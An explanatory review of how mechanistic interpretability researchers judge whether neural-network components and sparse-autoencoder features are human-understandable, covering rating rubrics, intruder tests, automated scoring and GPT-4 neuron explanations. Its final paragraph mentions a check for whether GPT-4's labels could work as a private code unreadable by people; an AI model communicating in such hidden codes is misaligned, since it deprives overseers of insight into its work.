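# Who decides that a decomposition of a neural network is human-understandable

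## What is a decomposition of a network, and what would it mean to understand a part?

A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which a training process adjusts until the program does its task well. Nobody writes the steps the program follows, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover them by examining the inside of the network. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review with contributors from many laboratories, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) describe the usual procedure. Researchers split the network into parts, propose a description of what each part does, and then test the description. The split is called a decomposition, and each part is called a component.

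Papers in this field often report that some components are "interpretable" or "human-understandable". There is no standard test for this, so somebody has to judge. In *Zoom In* (2020), an essay that set much of the field's agenda, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues remarked that researchers had no shared sense of how to evaluate one another's work. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic looked for a suitable metric, and reported in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) that they had found none they trusted more than human judgment.

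### Neurons, attention heads and circuits

Most of this work now concerns language models, which process text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assign a probability to every possible next token. For each token, the model keeps a long list of numbers that its layers update one after another. Attention heads and neurons do most of the updating. An attention head computes how much weight to give each earlier token and adds a mix of their contents to the current token's list. A neuron uses only the current token's list. It takes a weighted sum of the numbers and passes it through a simple function, such as ReLU, which turns negative values into zero. The result is the neuron's activation, and the neuron "fires" when its activation is above zero or some chosen threshold.

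On the output side, the model multiplies the neuron's activation by a fixed list of numbers that belongs to that neuron and adds the product to the token's list (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). Understanding a neuron therefore means knowing both what makes it fire and what its firing adds to the token's list.

Researchers hope to explain whole behaviors by tracing how a network's components pass signals to one another. For example, a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 detects cars by combining signals from the previous layer for windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. Olah and colleagues, who described this neuron, called a connected set of components like this a circuit. A circuit is easy to understand when each component in it represents one thing.

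Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to more than one concept, while monosemantic neurons respond to only one. One neuron in InceptionV1 fires on cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. In the small language model that Bricken and colleagues studied, a single neuron fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. According to Olah and colleagues, the trouble is that when a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, one weight stands for 25 connections, which nobody can consider one by one. Sharkey and colleagues report that attention heads are polysemantic too.

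Olah and colleagues suggested that training produces neurons like these because they save space. In InceptionV1, they found a layer with a clean car detector, followed by a layer in which the car signal seemed to spread over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. They reasoned that as long as cars and dogs rarely appear in the same picture, later layers can still tell them apart, and the network needs fewer neurons. They named this phenomenon superposition. In October 2026 Cammarata, one of the essay's co-authors, withdrew this interpretation of the same weights. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argued that no later neuron recovers the car signal from the dog neurons, so the example was ordinary composition.

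Superposition is only one possible cause of polysemantic neurons. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three others. The simplest is that a network with room for all its concepts may still store them along combinations of neurons. Bricken and colleagues give an example with four equally common situations, A, B, C and D, each calling for a different next token, and a model with one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires only on A, the model gets A right and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favors the polysemantic neuron, even though nothing is in superposition.

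### The sparse autoencoder

If concepts lie along combinations of neurons, which researchers call directions, then someone who inspects neurons one at a time is inspecting the wrong objects. The most popular tool for finding better ones is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, much smaller network that researchers train on the first network's activations. Let $x$ be the list of activations in one layer for one token. In the notation of Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, the autoencoder computes

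$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

and training adjusts its weights to make the following quantity small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1$$

The first formula, the encoder, turns $x$ into a longer list $h$, with one entry for each direction in a learned dictionary. The decoder multiplies each direction (a column of $W_D$, held at a fixed length) by its entry in $h$, called its activation, and adds the results to get $\hat{x}$, an approximate copy of $x$. A direction together with its activation is a feature. The first term of $\mathcal{L}$ is the squared error of the copy. The second is the sum of the activations multiplied by $\lambda$, which the researcher picks. With $\lambda = 0.1$, adding a feature with an activation of 1 lowers $\mathcal{L}$ only if it cuts the squared error by more than 0.1. Most entries of $h$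 therefore end up at zero.

Bricken and colleagues applied this to a model with a single layer of 512 neurons. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors and focused on one with 4,096.

No term in $\mathcal{L}$ measures human understanding. The objective rewards only accurate copies and short lists of active features. The hope is that the things worth noticing in text are also sparse (most sentences have nothing to do with DNA, for example), so a sparse code will tend to line up with them. That hope is reasonable, but Sharkey and colleagues point out that, at the extreme, a huge dictionary with one entry for every data point would copy perfectly with one active feature at a time and explain nothing. Bricken and colleagues also tried scoring their dictionaries by total information content, but the score did not generally track how interpretable the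 features looked to them. They fell back on a mixture of signals, the first of which was whether the features seemed interpretable on inspection.

The objective also doesn't depend on anything the network computes after $x$. A feature could reflect a regularity in the training text that is present in the activations but that the rest of the network doesn't use. Because training never uses a feature's effect on the output, Bricken and colleagues were able to use that effect as an independent check.

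### Three claims in one word

Calling a component interpretable can mean at least three things, which I'll call the pattern claim, the prediction claim and the use claim. The pattern claim is that a person who looks at inputs on which the component fires sees a common pattern. The prediction claim is stronger: a short description, or label, predicts when the component will fire on new inputs. The use claim is that the label correctly describes what the network uses the component for.

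Suppose a hypothetical component is labeled "days of the week". Its twenty top-activating examples, the inputs on which it fires most strongly, all contain "Monday", "Friday" or the like, so the label describes a real pattern in them. But in a sample of 1,000 inputs drawn from all those that make the component fire, weakly or strongly, only 350 contain a day of the week. The others are opening hours, prices and football results. The label's specificity, the share of firing inputs that fit it, is therefore 35%. In another sample of 1,000 inputs that do contain a day of the week, the component fires on 400, so the label's sensitivity, the share of fitting inputs that make the component fire, is 40%. Anyone who used the label to predict when the component fires would do badly.

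Suppose instead that both figures are above 95%. The prediction claim then holds, but the use claim could still be false. To test it, a researcher intervenes, for instance by setting the component's activation to zero while the network runs. The output might not change at all, because nothing later in the network depends on the component. Or the model might become worse at predicting the numeral and the month in "Tuesday, 14 March", but no worse at anything to do with weekdays as such. In that case, the network uses the component to anticipate a date, so the label "days of the week" correctly describes what activates the component but not how the network uses it.

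*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a real example of this, a neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that raises the probability of the token "John" both when the text concerns the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's automatically written label covers only what makes it fire and doesn't mention "John". This case also shows that the three claims don't each depend on the one before. Password cracking and the Gospels have no obvious common pattern, so a person who sees only the inputs would probably call the neuron polysemantic, yet one word describes its use.

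Bricken and colleagues tested all three claims on a feature that they labeled as Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires. That share rises from 25% where the feature is barely active to 98% where it is strongly active. Sensitivity was less consistent, as the feature missed several instances of the Arabic prefix for "the", where a different feature fired instead. When they removed the feature's contribution, the model got worse at predicting Arabic text. These results are good evidence for the label on all three claims. But they chose the feature because a computer can recognize Arabic characters automatically, and they acknowledged that it was cherry-picked. They give a feature about fantasy games as an example where nobody has a simple formula for deciding which texts count.

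Across many features, prediction and steering are only loosely related. Wang and colleagues trained 90 autoencoders on three language models and scored each one on how well its labels predicted when its features fired, and on how well amplifying those features steered the model's writing toward the labeled concept. The rank correlation between the two scores was about 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. It dropped to roughly zero when they selected the features that most change the model's next-token predictions. The scores are for whole autoencoders, so they don't show whether any single label passes both tests, but they are a reason not to treat success on one test as evidence of success on the other.

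### Choices that come before the verdict

Before anyone calls the weekday component understandable, someone has chosen the units, the dataset, the examples to show, the wording a label may use, the judge and the pass mark. Each of these choices can change whether the component is judged understandable.

The choice of units is open again, after a few years in which it looked settled in favor of SAE features. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons give as sparse a basis as SAE features do. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a study from the interpretability company Goodfire, switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations of one model's expert neurons (neurons in blocks that the model turns on selectively), and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Within weeks, a group posting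 as inneratom-ai (2026) replied with *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. They ran a similar test on 23 models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. The number per token rose from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to about 286,000 in the largest. No person could read that many labels to follow one token, even if every label were perfect.

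The choice of dataset affects both which features an autoencoder learns and how people interpret a direction from examples. Sharkey and colleagues cite work showing that autoencoders trained on general text mostly lack good features for a model's refusal of harmful requests, while autoencoders trained on chat transcripts have them. They also cite a 2021 experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues on the language model BERT, in which human annotators gave the same direction very different meanings depending on which dataset the examples came from.

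Showing only a component's top-activating examples can make it look more understandable than it is. Bricken and colleagues warn that many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic when judged by these examples alone, and Sharkey and colleagues add that such examples often suggest a plausible label even for an arbitrarily chosen direction. The weekday component with 35% specificity would have passed if judged only on its top twenty examples.

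Wording is harder to specify. "Days of the week" might fail where "scheduling" passes, and "text about people's activities" would fit nearly anything. A label could also be a list, such as "weekdays, prices and football results". The person who writes it partly decides whether it describes one concept or three, and Tigges and colleagues accept that a neuron can count as monosemantic or polysemantic depending on what someone takes a single concept to be. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic that also activates, more weakly, on other voyages and steam engines. Cammarata more or less considers this one concept, but a stricter reader could disagree without getting any fact about the neuron wrong.

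The judge may be a person with a scoring rubric or a language model that uses the label to predict where the component fires. Each has its own habits of interpretation. Sharkey and colleagues worry that human interpreters project familiar concepts onto networks that may be using unfamiliar ones.

A pole is one sign, positive or negative, of a neuron's activation. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Cammarata also examined smaller sets more closely and found that, counting only strong activations, about 97% of the poles were not arbitrary mixtures. Cammarata says the number depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what the observer views as "one thing".

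## How do people judge whether a component is understandable?

The most direct method is for a researcher to study a component, form a view of what it does, and score how understandable it is. Bricken and colleagues did this with a random set of features and neurons from their one-layer language model. Adam Jermyn, a co-author, scored them without knowing which were features and which were neurons. Blinding stops a scorer from knowingly favoring features, but it doesn't remove every expectation he brings to the task. Jermyn had also designed the scoring rubric with another co-author, Nick Turner.

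The scorer starts by forming an interpretation from two kinds of evidence: the tokens on which the component fires, and the tokens it makes more likely to come next. He then awards points:

| What the scorer rates | Points |
|---|---|
| His confidence in the interpretation | 0–3 |
| How well the tokens on which the component fires fit it | 0–5 |
| How well the tokens it makes more likely fit it | 0–3 |
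| If some of those don't fit, whether the component affects them clearly less or more than the ones that do | 0–1 |
| How specific the interpretation is | 0–3 |

The maximum score is 14, because a component with full marks on the third row has no misfits to score on the fourth. Bricken and colleagues found features scoring above 8 "quite interpretable", but called this threshold very subjective.

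Most of the points depend on what makes the component fire. For example, the network uses the hypothetical "days of the week" component to predict dates. The component still scores 11 if the scorer is confident (3), all the tokens he sees it fire on are weekdays (5), and the interpretation is specific (3), even if none of the tokens it makes more likely fit the label. A component can therefore pass the threshold of 8 with a label that is wrong about its use, since only a score of 12 or more requires some match with the output.

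Jermyn scored activations across the whole range because polysemantic neurons can look monosemantic at their highest activations, a weakness his team saw in its own earlier work. The team divided each component's range, from zero to its maximum, into 11 equal intervals and sampled evenly from them. Jermyn scored each sampled interval separately, against an interpretation that had to cover the whole range.

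This was slow work. He scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons, an average of about two and a half of the 11 intervals per component. The median neuron scored 0, which means he couldn't form a hypothesis about it. The median feature interval scored 12.

Generous scoring is unlikely to explain a gap that wide, and the team's automated scores, which cover many more components, show a gap in the same direction. However, Jermyn graded each interpretation against the same kind of evidence he had used to form it and never had to predict anything new, so the study mainly supports the pattern claim. No second person scored the same components, so the study doesn't show how much another reader would have agreed. The median of 12 also describes only 89% of the dictionary, because the team had set aside 460 of its 4,096 features. Of these, 168 never fired in 100 million examples, and 292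 fired on fewer than one in a million and had other odd properties. The team reports that almost none of the very rare features are interpretable.

### Concepts a computer can recognize

For a few features, Bricken and colleagues also had a check that needs no rater. They wrote a formula, which they call a proxy, that estimates from the characters alone whether a piece of text belongs to a concept. For a string $s$, the proxy is

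$$\log \frac{P(s \mid \text{concept})}{P(s)}$$

The denominator is the product of the overall frequencies of the tokens in $s$. For DNA, the numerator is the probability of producing the text by picking each letter at random from A, T, C and G, each with probability ¼. Suppose that the tokens "AGT" and "GCC" each make up one in a million tokens. Together they have six letters, so the numerator is $(1/4)^6$, about 0.00024, while the denominator is $10^{-12}$. The logarithm of the ratio is about 19, and anything above zero counts as DNA. Because a token like "CAT" also occurs in ordinary text, the team always applied the formula to two or more tokens at once. For Arabic and Hebrew, the team used the known numerical ranges in which computers store each script's characters.

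They then compared the proxy with the feature's activation, token by token. The correlation was 0.8 for DNA, 0.74 for Arabic script (over 40 million tokens), 0.55 for Hebrew and 0.38 for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols.

Anyone can rerun such a check, and the scorer's hopes can't affect the number, though they can affect how people interpret it. When a feature and its proxy disagree, somebody has to decide which is wrong, and in these cases the team mostly blamed the proxy. They looked at a sample of disagreements for DNA and found that in all but two, the text really was DNA, written in a way that the formula missed, such as with a space between "TGG" and "AGT". They also argue that the base64 formula is too broad because it accepts hexadecimal strings, which have their own feature. Both explanations are plausible, but they rely on human judgment.

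### Telling firing inputs from the rest

If a task has a right answer, outsiders can use it to test a component without a rubric and without anyone putting the concept into words. This idea is older than sparse autoencoders. Topic models are programs that find recurring themes in a collection of documents and represent each theme by its most probable words. Their users generally assumed that the themes were meaningful. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Gerrish and colleagues (2009) set out to measure whether they were.

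One of their tests was word intrusion, described in Mayhew's (2013) slides about the paper. The researchers pick a theme at random and take its five most probable words. They add a sixth word that is improbable in this theme but probable in another, shuffle the six, and ask a worker on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk to find the odd one out. With "striker, referee, league, mortgage, goal, stadium", almost anyone would pick "mortgage". If the theme's words have no clear connection, people have to guess. Chang and colleagues compared three kinds of topic model this way and found that models that were better at predicting unseen text could have less meaningful themes. Similarly, an autoencoder trained only for accuracy and sparsity may learn components that people can't understand.

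Judy Borowski and colleagues designed a similar task for image classifiers, with two choices instead of six. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used it to compare nine classifiers. A participant sees the nine images that activate a component most strongly and the nine that activate it least. The participant then picks which of two new images, one from each extreme, activates the component more. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

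More than 1,900 Mechanical Turk workers in the study gave over 130,000 answers about 767 components, with about 30 people judging each component. Everyone did practice trials first, and the researchers mixed five obvious trials in with the 40 real ones to catch people who weren't paying attention. About 76,000 answers passed all the quality checks.

Participants were right about 80% of the time, with little difference between classifiers. Zimmermann and colleagues found no improvement from larger models or more training data. They had thought larger models might be easier to understand because they have more room to give each concept its own component. None of the newer classifiers beat GoogLeNet (InceptionV1), which was almost a decade old. For every classifier, synthetic images optimized to activate the component as strongly as possible helped participants less as references than ordinary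 photographs did.

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, brought the intruder test to SAE features in language models. They object to relying on written labels because a perfectly clear feature may score badly if its label is bad. They also question whether a feature must be describable in a few words to be understandable. They count a feature as interpretable if a person can distinguish inputs that activate it from inputs that don't.

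In their version, the rater sees five excerpts of 32 tokens each, and the feature fires in four of them. The fifth, the intruder, comes from text that activates other features but not this one. Highlighting marks the tokens on which the feature fires. In the intruder, it marks about as many tokens at random, so that missing highlights don't reveal the answer. The two authors took the test themselves, on 105 features from autoencoders they had trained on four layers of a small language model, SmolLM2. They found the intruder 64% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%.

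The 64% is closer to the 80% for image classifiers than it looks, because a random guess is right 20% of the time with five choices and 50% of the time with two. If a rater either sees the pattern or guesses at random, 64% with five choices means seeing the pattern in 55% of trials, and 80% with two choices means seeing it in 60%.

Each trial has a right answer, so the researchers had much less room to be generous to their own features than Jermyn did. But a rater can pass with only a rough idea of the feature. If four excerpts mention weekdays and the intruder is about enzymes, raters will find the intruder equally easily whether they think the feature concerns weekdays, appointments or office life. The test would need closer intruders, such as an excerpt with a date but no weekday, to tell these ideas apart. A feature with two clear meanings, however, may do badly. If two excerpts mention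 weekdays and two are football results, the intruder is harder to pick out because the other excerpts don't all match each other either.

### Strong and weak activations

The 80% for image classifiers comes from the easiest version of the task, in which one new image is among the most activating in the dataset and the other is among the least. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the task for two classifiers with slightly less extreme images. Accuracy dropped sharply even when the strong image came from the 99th percentile, meaning that it activated the component more than 99% of the dataset did. With synthetic reference images, it fell almost to chance. Accuracy was lower still at the 95th percentile. The size of a component's drop had little to do with how well people had done on the easiest version.

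This test would be unfair if components had a separate cluster of very strong activations with its own meaning, because the reference images would then illustrate something different from the new ones. The researchers looked for such clusters and found none. The activations form a single peak that tapers off smoothly. Participants had apparently learned what the most extreme images look like, but not much about what the component does in general.

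SAE features seem to do better than image classifiers at lower activation strengths. Paulo and Belrose divided each feature's activations into deciles by strength and took all four firing excerpts in a trial from the same decile. Human accuracy averaged 78% in the highest deciles. It was up to 20 points lower in the lowest deciles, but still well above chance, and the most readable features stayed above 75% throughout. Test design may explain part of the difference from image classifiers. Raters in the intruder test could compare weak activations with other weak ones, while participants in the image study had only the extremes as a guide.

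Jermyn's scores also showed that his interpretations fit better in intervals of stronger activation. Bricken and colleagues suggest that an autoencoder may learn a direction at a slight angle to the right one, which would make the feature behave inconsistently when it is weakly active.

Paulo and Belrose ran a variant of the intruder test in which all five excerpts activate the same feature and the intruder differs only in activation strength. They gave the task to the language model Llama 3.1 70B. If a feature only registers whether one concept is present, strong and weak excerpts should look alike, and the model should pick the intruder about 20% of the time. When four excerpts came from the top decile of activation strength and one from the bottom, it was right 51% of the time. With the strengths reversed, it was right about 13% of the time, which is worse than chance. Paulo and Belrose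 conclude that most of these features can't be both monosemantic and simply on or off. A label written from strong examples may describe only part of what the feature responds to.

### Replacing the rater with a model

Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that having people test all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 components would take more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. A year later, in *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) automated the two-choice task with their Machine Interpretability Score.

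Their method relies on DreamSim, a model that rates how alike two images are and that its developers tuned to human judgments of similarity. Let $E^+$ and $E^-$ be the strongly and weakly activating reference images, and let $q^+$ and $q^-$ be the two new images, of which $q^+$ is the right answer. Write $s(q, E)$ for the average similarity between an image and a reference set. The predicted chance of a correct choice is

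$$p = \sigma\Big(\alpha\big[\,(s(q^+,E^+) - s(q^+,E^-)) - (s(q^-,E^+) - s(q^-,E^-))\,\big]\Big)$$

The first difference measures how much more $q^+$ resembles the strong references than the weak ones, and the second does the same for $q^-$. If the first is much larger, the choice is easy. The function $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. The constant $\alpha$ sets how quickly that probability rises, and the researchers fitted it to the human scores of 5% of the components. A component's score is the average of $p$ over 20 trials.

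Across individual components, the correlation with the human scores from 2023 was 0.80. Each of those scores rests on only about 30 answers, so some of the variation is chance, and the researchers estimate that a perfect predictor would reach only about 0.82. For averages over whole models, the correlation was 0.98. In a harder test, they predicted how people would do before collecting the answers. In each of two classifiers, they picked the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring components that people hadn't yet judged, and recruited 236 new participants. Participants did best on the high-scoring components, worst on the low-scoring ones, and in between on randomly chosen ones.

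The method made it possible to score more than 70 million components in 835 models. Scoring them with human participants would have cost over a billion dollars. Average scores per model ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet had the highest. More accurate classifiers tended to have lower scores.

The formula predicts people's accuracy about as well as anything could, even though it only compares how alike images look. So people may also be matching pictures by resemblance, without working out what the component detects. A component that fires on wedding cakes, veils and church doors would be easy to name but might score badly because the pictures look so different. The automated score also uses only the most extreme images, so it doesn't address the drop in accuracy at the 99th percentile.

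Language models can take the same intruder test as people. Paulo and Belrose regard human evaluation as the gold standard and accept a model as a rater only to the extent that it agrees with people. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores for the 105 features had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the human scores. Gemini Flash 2.0 and Llama 3.1 70B agreed with the humans nearly as well. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B found the intruder only 27% of the time, and its correlation with the human scores was 0.52. Another method needs less compute and uses a small model to check whether the firing excerpts have similar meanings. Its correlation was 0.78 after Paulo and Belrose fine-tuned the small model on features from another network, but only 0.42 without fine-tuning.

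Two human raters' scores for 40 features had a correlation of 0.87. Claude's scores had a correlation of 0.86 with one rater's and 0.69 with the other's. These numbers are rough because each person saw only three to five trials per feature, and with four trials a feature can only score 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%.

People mostly scored higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, on the same features. The paper takes this as good news, because it suggests that Claude isn't relying on convoluted patterns that humans can't see. But a much stronger model could pass the test by spotting regularities that no person would notice, and its score would then no longer show that the feature is understandable to humans.

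### Rating a written label

None of these tasks can show whether a particular label is right. Crowdsourced studies usually test a label by showing people the component's top-activating images and asking how well the label matches them. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, argue that this method is misleading. In the terms used here, it measures specificity only at the highest activations and ignores sensitivity.

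A neuron might fire on all dogs, but most strongly on golden retrievers. If raters see only its top images, which all show golden retrievers, they will approve the label "golden retriever", which is too narrow. They will also approve "animal", which is far too broad, because every image they see shows an animal.

Oikarinen and colleagues instead measure how well the label tracks the neuron across all images, using the correlation coefficient

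$$\rho = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{(a_i - \mu_a)(c_i - \mu_c)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_c}$$

Here $a_i$ is the neuron's activation on image $i$, $c_i$ records whether the labeled concept is present, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the means and standard deviations. The label "golden retriever" would score lower because other dogs also activate the neuron, and "animal" would score lower because cats and birds don't.

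The activations take little compute, but people have to supply every $c_i$. The researchers used a standard set of 50,000 images and paid Mechanical Turk workers 6 cents for every 15 images, or 0.4 cents per judgment. With three raters per image, judging the whole set for a single neuron and label would cost $600.

Rater error makes the problem worse. In a small trial with unambiguous concepts such as "lizard", workers were wrong about 13% of the time. If a concept appears in 50 of the 50,000 images, one rater with that error rate would correctly mark about 44 of them, but would also mark about 6,500 images that don't contain it. Taking the majority vote of three independent raters would still leave about 2,300 false marks and 48 correct ones.

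Their first remedy is to choose the images carefully. If raters saw 90 images picked at random, there would be a 91% chance that none contained the concept. So the researchers use SigLIP, a model that estimates how well an image matches a phrase, to guess which images contain the concept. They then sample more heavily from the images that should affect the correlation most, mainly those that strongly activate the neuron and that SigLIP scores as likely to contain the concept. To keep this from biasing the estimate, they give each image a weight inversely proportional to its chance of being picked, so an image that was ten times as likely to be picked counts a tenth as much.

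The second remedy is to combine ratings with Bayes' rule. If $k$ out of $m$ raters see the concept, each rater is wrong with probability $\eta$, and $\pi$ is the probability of the concept before anyone has looked, then

$$P(\text{present}) = \frac{\pi(1-\eta)^k\eta^{m-k}}{\pi(1-\eta)^k\eta^{m-k} + (1-\pi)\,\eta^k(1-\eta)^{m-k}}$$

The researchers tried two choices of $\pi$. One is a flat 1% for every image, so that only the raters' answers distinguish one image from another. The other is SigLIP's own estimate, limited to between 0.1% and 99.9%. The choice matters a great deal, because a low SigLIP estimate can outweigh two raters who agree. If the raters' error rate is 13% and two of them see the concept, its probability rises from the flat 1% to 31%. With a SigLIP estimate of 50%, it rises to 98%, but with an estimate of 0.1%, it rises only to about 4%.

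In 2025 the researchers estimated that better sampling reduced costs about 30-fold and the noise correction about 5-fold. *Beyond Top Activations*, the version that Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026, revised these figures to about 13-fold and 3-fold, or 40-fold together. These savings are relative to random sampling at the same accuracy. In the 2025 study, evaluating each pair of neuron and label cost 72 cents, for 90 images and two raters. At that price, the researchers expected their estimates to be off by about 16% with the flat 1% and about 12% with SigLIP's estimates.

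They used the method to compare five programs that write labels, on 100 random neurons from each of two image classifiers. Two of the programs, MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect, rely on large language models. The average correlations in the 2025 version were:

| Labeling program | ResNet-50, flat 1% | ResNet-50, SigLIP | ViT-B-16, flat 1% | ViT-B-16, SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.178 | 0.211 | 0.151 | 0.238 |
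| CLIP-Dissect | 0.150 | 0.182 | 0.123 | 0.186 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.158 | 0.166 | 0.067 | 0.090 |
| MAIA | 0.122 | 0.131 | 0.094 | 0.152 |
| INVERT | 0.126 | 0.164 | 0.077 | 0.121 |

Linear Explanations, an earlier method by two of the same researchers, came first in every column. The researchers attribute this to the fact that it is the only one of the five methods that fits its labels to the whole range of activations. The language-model programs can write detailed and accurate labels, but they work from the images that produce the strongest activations, so their labels are often too specific to cover weaker activations.

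The choice of noise correction had little effect on the ranking. On ViT-B-16 the order is the same either way. On ResNet-50, Describe-and-Dissect is second with the flat 1% and CLIP-Dissect is second with SigLIP, but the gap between them with the flat 1% is smaller than the statistical error. The change does match the result the researchers got when they scored the labels with SigLIP instead of people, where CLIP-Dissect was also ahead on ResNet-50, by 0.190 to 0.153. The winning program also uses SigLIP to produce its labels, so a correction based on SigLIP may inflate its score, but it wins with the flat 1% as well.

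All of these correlations are low. Even with the highest, 0.238, the label accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the neuron's activation. Rater errors and the restriction to one concept per label both lower the correlations, but a typical label here is clearly a poor guide to what the neuron does across the whole dataset.

### Raters who know the subject

Oikarinen and colleagues point out that Mechanical Turk workers aren't experts, so their ratings may favor simple labels over ones that take specialist knowledge to recognize. Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), of the health-technology company Doctolib, asked specialists instead in *Explanations that Transfer*. They trained sparse autoencoders on the numerical summaries that a medical search engine makes of questions and documents. A language model then wrote a label for each feature, such as "kidney stones" or "infant health".

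Five medical experts read 30 feature labels, each paired with a passage of text, and rated how likely the feature was to fire on that passage, from 1 ("definitely not") to 4 ("definitely yes"). The feature did fire in half of the cases. The experts' average rating had a correlation of 0.81 with whether the feature fired, and it was right for 27 of the 30 passages. In the other three, the feature fired but the experts, on average, rated it unlikely to.

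This tests the prediction claim directly, with readers who know the subject, and they did well. But the researchers drew the 30 features at random from the 60 with the highest automated scores, out of a dictionary of 3,072, so the experts saw only features whose firing a language model had already predicted successfully from their labels. In the automated test on a broader set of features, the average correlation was only 0.44. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers calculated the automated one separately for each feature, but the difference gives some idea of how unusual the experts' features were.

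The sample is also small. With 27 right out of 30, the true accuracy for features like these could plausibly be from about 74% to 97%. Each feature came with only one passage, so the result can't show whether the experts understood any particular feature. The panel was also not fully independent, since the five clinicians work with Doctolib.

In the automated part of the study, Bouchacourt and Brison gave a small medical language model either a feature's short written label or a selection of example texts, and asked it to predict when the feature would fire. The average correlation was 0.44 with labels and 0.31 with examples, so labels worked better, at least for this model. Paulo and Belrose had concluded from their own results that examples are enough for a person to tell when a feature fires, which would make labels unnecessary.

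## How does a language model explain a component and grade the explanation?

Even where labels work well, people can't write and grade enough of them to cover a whole network. Oikarinen and colleagues estimate that a full human evaluation of a few thousand neurons in one model could cost $1 million. In May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI used the language model GPT-4 to label and score every neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion weights (*Language models can explain neurons in language models*). Most automated interpretability since then is a variation on their method.

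### Explain, simulate and score

*Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes the steps. Researchers ran 50,000 pieces of text through GPT-2 XL and collected the 20 on which a given neuron fired most strongly. GPT-4 read these texts, together with the neuron's activations, and wrote a short explanation of what makes the neuron fire. A separate copy of GPT-4, called the simulator, then received the explanation and some evaluation texts, but no activations. It predicted how strongly the neuron would fire on each token, from 0 to 10.

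Like the score for image labels described earlier, this one is a correlation coefficient, here between the true activations $a_t$ and the predictions $\hat{a}_t$. OpenAI's code computes it over the tokens of all the texts at once, as Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, sets out:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

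Suppose a neuron has the label "days of the week" and its true activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 6. The simulator predicts 0, 2, 9, 0 and 5. The means are 2.8 and 3.2, the numerator is 57.2, and the two sums of squares are 60.8 and 58.8, so the correlation is $r = 57.2/\sqrt{60.8 \times 58.8}$, or about 0.96. The false alarm on the second token lowers $r$ only slightly. Missing a whole meaning lowers it more: if the last token belongs to a football result, which the label doesn't cover, and the simulator predicts 0 there instead of 5, $r$ drops to 0.68. Doubling every prediction would not change $r$, because a correlation measures the pattern of the activations and not their absolute strength.

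The result also depends on the evaluation texts. Most neurons fire rarely, so random text gives the simulator few activations to predict. The team therefore also reported scores on a mixture of top-activating and random texts. These "top-and-random" scores were higher, but they mostly measure how well a label distinguishes text that activates the neuron most strongly from text that doesn't activate it.

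OpenAI reported that the vast majority of labels scored poorly. Just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had a label scoring at least 0.8, and most of those neurons were not very interesting. Chen found an average score of 0.16 in a sample of 400 from the full set of neurons. Scores were even lower for larger subject models.

A low score can mean that the neuron has no short description, that GPT-4 failed to find one that exists, or that the simulator failed to use the one it was given. Bills and colleagues also had contractors write labels, and GPT-4's were worse, which suggests that GPT-4 was at least part of the problem. Atkinson and Feucht add that GPT-4 was a worse simulator than people were. GPT-4's labels improved when it proposed possible counterexamples and revised the labels after seeing how the neuron responded to those counterexamples.

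The team also considered whether a label might work as a private code, helping GPT-4 predict a neuron's activity in a way people couldn't follow. They found that people preferred the labels with high scores, which makes it unlikely that high scores usually come from such a code. This doesn't show that people could predict the neuron's activity from its label, since someone can prefer the better of two bad labels.

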